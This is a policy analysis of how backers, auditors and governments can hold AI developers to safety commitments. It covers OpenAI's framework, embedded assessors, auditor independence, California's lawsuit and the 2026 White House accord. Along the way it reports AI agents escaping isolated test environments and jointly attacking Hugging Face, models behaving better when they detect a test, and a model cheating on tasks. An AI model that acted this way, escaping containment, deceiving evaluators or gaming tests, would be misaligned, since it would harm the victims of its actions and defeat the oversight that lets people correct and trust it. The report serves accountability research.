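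| Smallest harm that counts | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other policies | Covered, though the approach is exploratory |

The critics are right about the halt, which is the most important difference. Their criticism about outside testing is weaker, because the older promise already let OpenAI decide when a model needed it. The newer framework also covers much smaller disasters and has a category for loss of control over a model, while the older one mostly treats autonomy as a subject for research. So "narrower" fairly describes what OpenAI promises to do about its most dangerous models, but not the range of harms it promises to consider.

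Legal force may have led OpenAI to make the weaker promise in its newer framework. A company that can be fined for breaking its own document has an obvious reason to write "may" instead of "will", and OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. Anthropic has also put its legal obligations in a separate compliance document. However, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the halt still formally applies. Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause suggests that companies also weaken promises that have no legal force, since it cited competition, politics and feasibility rather than fear of penalties. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have written in the newer document if breaking it had carried no penalty.

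The wording is probably cautious because it is legally binding. OpenAI now has a modest promise that a state can enforce and a stronger one that only OpenAI can enforce, so a backer should find out which one a contract refers to.

The stronger promise was soon tested. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some of the work, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding. OpenAI had written in its framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. But it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

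OpenAI could reply that the framework asked it only to specify safeguards, and that it did so for Astra. Those safeguards included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection against theft. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these measures when it needed them, although the framework was meant to supply standards in advance. The objection is strong, because a developer that writes the standard after seeing the model can easily write one that the model will meet.

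OpenAI has since shown that it can pause development without a contract requiring it. In November it said it had paused internal training and held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). This resembles staged support, with the company as both developer and backer. But this is OpenAI's own account, and the company tightened its rules after an attack that had brought it heavy public criticism.

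### Paying for safety instead

Rewards avoid the problem of a backer that cannot bring itself to stop its support, because the backer loses nothing by withholding a bonus. Arbel, a law professor, proposes a set of rewards for the United States. Developers would get a tax credit for safety research, and customers would get a credit of perhaps 10% for using certified systems. Companies that lead on safety would get priority in government procurement and faster security clearance. About three organisations a year would receive a presidential medal, and a public leaderboard would show who had solved recognised safety problems first. A safe harbour is a similar reward, in the form of legal protection.

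Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies tax relief for work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on, and hundreds of new drugs followed. He thinks a credit could likewise persuade a rich AI company to assign its next team of engineers to safety. He also argues that rewards are politically easier than rules while Washington is hostile to regulation.

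The main objection is that these schemes pay for what a company can display. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so a company could claim a reward for work it was doing anyway. He answers that auditors would check the claims, and that companies would gain too little from elaborate attempts to game the schemes to justify risking their reputations.

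A company that already spends 100 on making its models more reliable can call this safety research and collect 20 from a 20% credit without changing anything. The government could limit this by paying only for spending above the previous year's level. The comparison with drugs is also incomplete, because a company must satisfy a regulator that a drug for a rare disease works before selling it, but no comparable body decides whether a new safety technique works.

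Errors in verification also raise the bonus needed to make developers careful. In the earlier worked example, any bonus above 1.1 was enough if the checks made no mistakes. If careful developers pass the check 95% of the time and careless ones 30%, the bonus has to exceed about 1.7, and some of the money goes to careless developers.

Arbel claims that companies can't easily fake the achievements that bring prestige. His evidence is mixed. Workplaces in a voluntary US safety programme, which rewards them with a flag and a public listing, have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. But the safest workplaces are also the most likely to apply, so the programme may identify safe workplaces more than it makes workplaces safer. With a leaderboard, researchers would concentrate on the listed problems and neglect unlisted dangers, which is the fault Holmström and Milgrom described.

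The medal looks more promising, because winners would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. Other laboratories could then test them, and a technique that failed elsewhere would soon lose its good reputation. A government could also withhold part of the prize until several competitors had adopted the winner's method, since they would be unlikely to spend their own money on a method that only appeared to improve safety.

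## Can an outsider tell whether a condition has been met?

Staged payments worked in the earlier example because the reviewers passed 95% of careful developers and only 30% of careless ones. How close a real assessor can get to those invented rates depends on what it has to check and how much the developer lets it see.

Suppose a backer requires a developer to prevent its models from attacking other companies' computers. An assessor could check whether the developer followed its procedure, such as testing each model and having a named person approve the results. It could also check whether the developer's monitoring would catch an attack, or whether the model would refrain from attempting one even in situations nobody has tested. A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, even a perfect monitor would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not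 run its monitors on those tests.

### What does each claim require?

An assessor can learn from public documents what a developer has promised, but not what its staff did. The assessor can measure a model's abilities and try to get past its ordinary safeguards by sending it questions. To find out what the model could do without those safeguards, the assessor needs a version with them removed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside experts in biology and cybersecurity received such versions of GPT-5. Some also read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

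An assessor with training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) can investigate where a behaviour came from, for example whether training rewarded deception. Internal records and staff interviews provide evidence about the company that even a complete copy of the model would not, such as whether a manager read the test results before approving the model.

| Claim | Access needed | What an assessor can establish now |
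|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its procedure | Internal records, logs and staff interviews | Usually whether it did, if the developer opens its records |
| The safeguard works | The final version of the safeguard, and permission to attack it | That it fails, or that it survived a particular set of attacks |
| The model is safe | Checkpoints, training data, reasoning and records of internal use | That a risk looks low, or no higher than with earlier models |

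An assessor can prove that a safeguard fails by breaking it, but a failed attempt shows only that one team could not break it in the time available. In July and August 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. They had assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

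The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the model's final safeguards blocked all verified serious attempts to misuse it for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test that version. In both cases a backer would have known that outsiders had examined the safeguard, but would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI to know whether the repaired one worked. A condition on safeguards should therefore require a second test after the repair.

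Nobody can currently establish that a highly capable model is safe in every situation, so careful assessors make narrower claims. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it was compared with (*Scheming research*). Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. If the earlier models were dangerous, GPT-5.6 Sol could be equally dangerous and still get this result.

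Assessors can also examine a developer's argument instead of the model. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim, though this does not mean that the risk was high.

In August, Anthropic made a new case that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a backer had tied a payment to low risk, Anthropic would have received it, but if the payment had depended on staying below the threshold, Anthropic and the backer would now be arguing over whether it was due.

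Even a model's abilities can be hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model.

### What does a weaker review cost?

Suppose careful developers still pass a review 95% of the time, but careless developers pass 80% of the time, perhaps because the assessor sees only models and staff the developer chose. Care then raises the chance of receiving a bonus by only 15 percentage points. The bonus must exceed 1.1 ÷ 0.15, or about 7.3, instead of the earlier 1.7, to outweigh the 1.1 that a developer gains by skipping care.

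A careful developer would receive about 7 of this on average. Taking care reduces outsiders' expected loss by 9, so a donor who wants to protect them still prevents slightly more harm than it spends. If careless developers pass more than about 83% of the time, the average payment exceeds the harm it prevents.

Staged support suffers too. A careless developer now receives 20 + 0.80 × 30 + 0.64 × 50, or 76 of the promised 100.

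| | Careless developers pass 30% | Careless developers pass 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed to induce care | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Average paid to a careless developer, out of 100 | 33.5 | 76 |
| Share of the money that reaches careful developers | 74% | 55% |
| Probability that a developer is careful after two passes | 91% | 59% |
| Value to a developer of being careful before the first review | 50 | 12 |

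The third and fourth rows assume that the backer starts with equal numbers of careful and careless developers. If only one in five is careful, two passes raise the probability that a developer is careful from 20% to 26%. A backer would need seven passes at the weaker review to learn as much as from one pass at the stronger one, even if the reviews were independent of each other.

Failing the weaker review is still informative, however. If half of all developers are careful, 80% of those that fail it are careless. A backer that has only a weak review should therefore still act on a failure, even though a pass provides little reassurance.

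### Models that recognise a test

A review can also be less reliable because a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models such as o3 to avoid covert misbehaviour, which reduced it from around 13% to 0.4% of cases. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that detecting the test itself lowered the rate of misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test.

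In the staged example, a careless developer's model passes 30% of reviews. If the model recognised about 71% of reviews as tests and always behaved well in those, its pass rate would rise to 80%, even if no one at the company cheated. A second review might have the same flaw, so the backer would learn even less from two passes than the calculation above implies.

According to Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, the assessor Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in early testing but gave no formal assessment. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without much more work. A backer's contract should allow the assessor to report that the evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise, the assessor will have to present a lack of evidence as a pass or a fail.

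A model has less reason to suspect a test during ordinary work inside the company, so records of how it behaved there avoid part of this problem, but only the developer has those records.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of self-reporting

Many safety conditions rely on the developer to report its own incidents. In July 2026, however, the victim of a serious incident was the first to report it publicly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then moved to contain them. California alleges that there had been earlier signs.

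Suppose OpenAI had promised a backer to report any serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It could have reported on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, and kept its promise. A deadline like this gives more time to a developer that monitors its models badly. The backer could instead count the 24 hours from the incident, which would make late discovery a breach, or keep the deadline and also require a minimum level of monitoring. It should also accept reports from victims, who may have noticed more than the developer.

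Outsiders learned much more on 26 August, when OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Three outside researchers worked on this investigation. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read everything in that time, each would have had to get through nearly 4,000 messages and files a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong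 or overconfident.

The reviewers could still establish roughly how many agents took part and what they did, though their explanation of why is less certain. But a backer deciding whether OpenAI had broken a condition on containment would have had enough evidence by late August, about six weeks after the attack. Outsiders could hardly have reconstructed the attack without the company's records.

### What have the developers agreed to?

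In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI then published a list of priorities and principles for assessors, one of which was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them.

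On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still awaited agreement on its scope.
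- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will judge how good OpenAI's own tests are at detecting deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct unwanted behaviour during training.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish some of its findings. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had earlier considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, which could make OpenAI's models safer without helping a backer judge whether OpenAI had kept a promise.

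Anthropic's closest equivalent to an audit is its agreement with METR, announced in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
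| Scale | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December | Six staff |
| Main limits on access | Agreed models, periods and questions | Selected models and tests, with requests for more | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Main limits on publication | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence | The same, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
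| What the assessor can say about redactions | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Whether it disputes them |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to interview staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

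Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, although it can ask for others. It cannot publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo can therefore use the interviews to find evidence, but it may find it hard to quote an employee who says that a manager skipped a required test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI did agree not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

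Employees also have to be willing to talk to assessors. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. The dismissals, thezvi notes, could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors, whether or not they were justified.

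The new terms are still better than the old ones. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. After the summer's monitoring exercise, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from it. Transluce can now reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused. A backer can learn something from a refusal, especially if a contract specifies in advance which refusals count as a failed review.

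None of the four assessments focuses on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi also points out. An outsider with access to records could settle that claim more reliably than any other, and it is the one most backers would write into a contract. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release a model. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded assessors can, among other things, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

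When OpenAI announced its four assessments, they had produced no public findings. Anthropic's assessors have published more, including METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The nonprofit SecureBio has also reviewed how an earlier report covered biological and chemical weapons, but it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where assessors need the company's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier, where it has employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

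"Independently assessed" could therefore describe very different amounts of scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish them, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. It recommended the lowest level as a baseline for leading developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Transluce will use a simpler remedy, a published standard called AEF-1 for documenting the conditions under which an assessor worked.

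A backer could write a minimum level into its contract, so that a week of testing on a model the developer chose would not meet the condition. Higher levels take longer, though, so a thorough report may describe a model the developer has already replaced.

### Who should pay and choose the assessor?

An assessor with excellent access may still have reason to be lenient. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, directly for its assessments, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation, so Accenture has a lot to lose by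 upsetting its client.

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR also accepts no compensation but does take free access and model use from developers, according to its *Featured Research*. An unpaid assessor still needs the developer to invite it back. OpenAI chose its four assessors and must approve the Transluce staff who take part.

The best evidence on whether such arrangements matter comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required certain plants to have an annual pollution audit and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate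 team repeated some of the measurements to catch false readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. The true figure was 59%, according to the repeat measurements. If every plant the auditors reported was in fact over the limit, they passed about 88% of the plants that broke it, which is worse than the weak review in the example above. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The new system also led the plants to cut their pollution.

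The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) isolates the effect of payment somewhat better but has no random assignment. It examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply other companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit, and when the same individual had audited the factory before. The finding about repeat auditors is a problem for AI, because an assessor that already knows a developer's systems can do much more in six weeks than a newcomer could.

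A group of backers could copy the Gujarat system by paying into a common fund, having someone other than the developer assign the assessor, and hiring a second team to repeat a random sample of the checks. But there are few qualified assessors. METR, for example, is already working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and was also investigating security incidents at each. Developers also worry that assessors could pass their secrets to rivals, so they would be reluctant to admit one chosen at random. To ease that worry, the backers could let each developer strike a few names from the list.

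Some claims would be harder to recheck than others. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the readings. A second assessor can examine the same logs to see whether a developer ran its tests, or attack the same safeguard. But if two assessors disagree about whether a model is safe, nobody has a correct measurement to compare their judgments with.

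## What have governments asked for in return for permission or leniency?

Governments can legally demand a developer's records, which a private backer has to negotiate to see, and they can grant permissions that the developer can't get elsewhere. If SoftBank had withdrawn in 2025, OpenAI could have looked for another investor, but it had no substitute for the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

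### The restructuring agreements

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that holds charitable assets in California, so both states supervise it. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. They obtained this concession, probably their most valuable, while they could still refuse permission.

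Bonta's office and OpenAI then signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. The next day, Jennings announced that she would not object. OpenAI could now turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which removed the cap on investors' profits and opened a path to selling shares to the public. OpenAI also kept the $10 billion that SoftBank would otherwise have withheld. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake in the new company that was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

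The same critics count 20 concessions in return. Four of them matter most for safety:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' gains.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board has to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
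- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. Within a year, a second director had to do the same.
- The company publishes a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

The first promise is less restrictive than it looks. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and vote for a hasty release without considering shareholders. The promise removes only one motive for haste, though probably an important one.

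The committee's powers mostly predate the agreements. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the memorandum continues its right of approval "consistent with current practice". Bonta and Jennings stopped OpenAI from weakening the committee during the restructuring, which was worth doing, but they did not create a new check. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company defines the precise right. OpenAI had to give Bonta a copy, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

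Besides safety commitments, Bonta bargained to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California. This is the first clause of the memorandum, and he listed it among his achievements in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The request is natural, but a state that makes it will find it harder to threaten measures that might drive the company away.

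### What could California do about a breach?

California gave its permission up front. Under the memorandum, Bonta "shall not object", provided that OpenAI's board approves the deal, that OpenAI has left out no important facts, and that nothing material changes in its business. None of these conditions depends on how safely OpenAI behaves later. If Bonta discovered that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that his consent was no longer valid, but he could not argue this on the basis of a careless release.

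The memorandum sets no penalties for breaking a promise. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't withdraw from its promises and Bonta can't cancel the deal in protest. SoftBank, by contrast, could have withheld $10 billion without going to court.

The state can ask a court to enforce the deal, and Bonta also reserved all his other legal rights. A court order is a serious remedy for breaking a promise that is easy to check, because a company that disobeys the order can be punished for contempt. If OpenAI had not named a second director, for example, a judge could have ordered it to do so. But to show that directors had weighed shareholders' gains in a safety decision, the state would need evidence of what they said and thought, and a court order about how they must reason is difficult to supervise.

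The nonprofit must also tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a reduction in the special shares that let the nonprofit appoint the company's directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum gives the state no veto, so to stop the change, the state would have to use its general powers over charities.

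The memorandum has a larger gap, because no clause specifically requires OpenAI to report a safety incident to the state. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations", but people could easily disagree about what that includes. Kolter is entitled to see whatever the company's board receives about safety, but he wouldn't learn about an escaped model this way if managers didn't tell the board.

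### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

The best evidence that the committee works comes from Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. It had also asked many times for more information before a final review, and some of these requests caused delays too. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony in its September 2026 review and calls it encouraging.

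Kolter's account shows that the committee's power to delay is real, but the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The committee already had this power before October 2025, and some of the delays may have happened then. Those delays would be evidence of good practice at OpenAI, not of anything the attorneys general achieved.

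The rest of the review is mostly critical. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. The members of the safety committee are part-time directors who depend on others to tell them what is happening.

On 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The choices to continue and then resume look like the safety and security decisions that the agreements were meant to cover, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them in time to intervene.

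*OpenAI Report Card*, by a second group of critics, argues that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The text only requires the company to supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But nine of that board's eleven members also sit on the company's board, so mostly the same people would make and receive any demand for more oversight.

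OpenAI appointed a second independent director, Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the one-year deadline. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy at the time of its 2017 grant. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

California's clause requires a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, an odd wording that could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Delaware's version requires only that two directors stay off the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies it. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the minimum but criticizes it for doing so at the last moment, during an uproar over safety. The timing may have been good public relations, but Christiano has worked on AI safety for years and is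 a more substantial choice than was needed just to fill a seat. Two other directors, appointed in July, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer.

The annual report is harder to assess. Critics took the first one to be due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and it is unclear whether OpenAI published it by then. The memorandum sets no date or required contents for the report and names nobody to judge whether it is adequate. *Not For Private Gain* proposed eight topics, including what the committee was told about security incidents, how many staff support the committee, and how often it has delayed a release. Bonta could have asked for the same list in 2025 with almost no burden on OpenAI.

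### California goes to court

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. His office subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

He based the suit on general laws that the state could have used even if it had never made a deal with OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's introduction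 does not mention the memorandum.

Bonta has practical reasons to prefer general law. The memorandum is mainly about who governs OpenAI, while he objects to how the company tested its models. The Unfair Competition Law also carries penalties, which the memorandum lacks.

OpenAI's promises matter in the case as public statements. Bonta alleges that the company misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested dangerous models under strict control and monitored them constantly. He also alleges that it failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, a developer's published promises would have some legal force even without a contract. That would help outsiders who relied on them, but it would also give developers a reason to promise less, as the cautious wording of OpenAI's legally binding framework suggests.

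Besides the profits from the alleged misconduct, the state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. If the court counted each of the 80 or so episodes in which OpenAI lost control of its agents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, a tiny amount for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer, but an order to change practices would probably matter more than the fines.

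Bonta is responsible for protecting the OpenAI Foundation's charitable assets, and any money the Foundation had to pay in a lawsuit would reduce them. A penalty on the company would also lower the value of the Foundation's stake. This is another reason to expect the state to care more about changing OpenAI's conduct than about taking its money.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is accurate, the quarterly meetings in the memorandum did not give the state the information it needed after the first serious incident. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published,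 its stronger safeguards, and a new system for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

The state could settle the suit by dropping its claims in return for new commitments. Bonta would then have a second chance to write the terms. A judge could make the settlement a court order, with deadlines for incident reports and a fixed penalty for missing them. OpenAI would have a strong reason to agree if it wanted to go public without a pending lawsuit.

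### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for less. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies will set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and have a committee of the board review their compliance. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
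|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The White House announced no consequence for missing these dates. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company without an auditor on 1 January will face no penalty and lose no permission. It may get bad publicity, and officials could become more willing to support binding rules. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor would take a bigger legal risk, because it might face a deception claim like the one California has brought.

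Oddly, each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. This could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards stricter. But the company picks and pays the auditor and writes the standards itself, so it could also hire someone agreeable and then set standards it already meets. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to worry about letting companies pick and pay their own auditors.

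Four weeks is also very little time to find a qualified assessor, agree on access and sign a contract. Six companies will be looking for assessors at once, and the best-known ones are already busy at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies could meet the deadline by hiring a large consultancy with little experience of testing AI models. A later deadline and a required minimum level of access would probably have produced better audits.

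### What became of the 2023 commitments?

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, and nine others joined later. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The government endorsed the companies at a time when Congress had passed no law on the subject.

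In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They scored each company on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for conduct it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

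These figures partly measure how much a company publishes. A company may protect its models well but say little about it, because a detailed description would help thieves. The 11 companies with zeros therefore did not necessarily have poor security, but outsiders could not tell whether they had kept their promise to the president, and nobody in government had the job of finding out.

A high score is also a limited guide to later conduct. OpenAI ranked first, but its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year. The commitments did not cover the isolation of test environments, so a company could keep all eight and still fail to contain its models. A backer could not have used the score to judge that risk.

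The 2026 accord improves on this by adding dates and external auditors. But it covers fewer companies, and the auditors have no stated duty to publish what they find. Researchers who wanted to repeat the 2025 exercise would again have to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

### Europe's year of grace

The European Union offered temporary leniency. Its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, which for the most capable models includes assessing severe risks, using external evaluators and reporting serious incidents.

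The European Commission said that for the first year it would assume that companies that had signed the code but not yet fully implemented it were acting in good faith, and would help them comply instead of accusing them of breaking the law. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission gave up little by granting this favour, because it had no power to fine any provider of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, whether or not the provider had signed. Signing still gave companies a clearer idea of what regulators would expect and some assurance that they could be open about early mistakes. Without that assurance, a company may keep an incomplete risk assessment private for fear of punishment.

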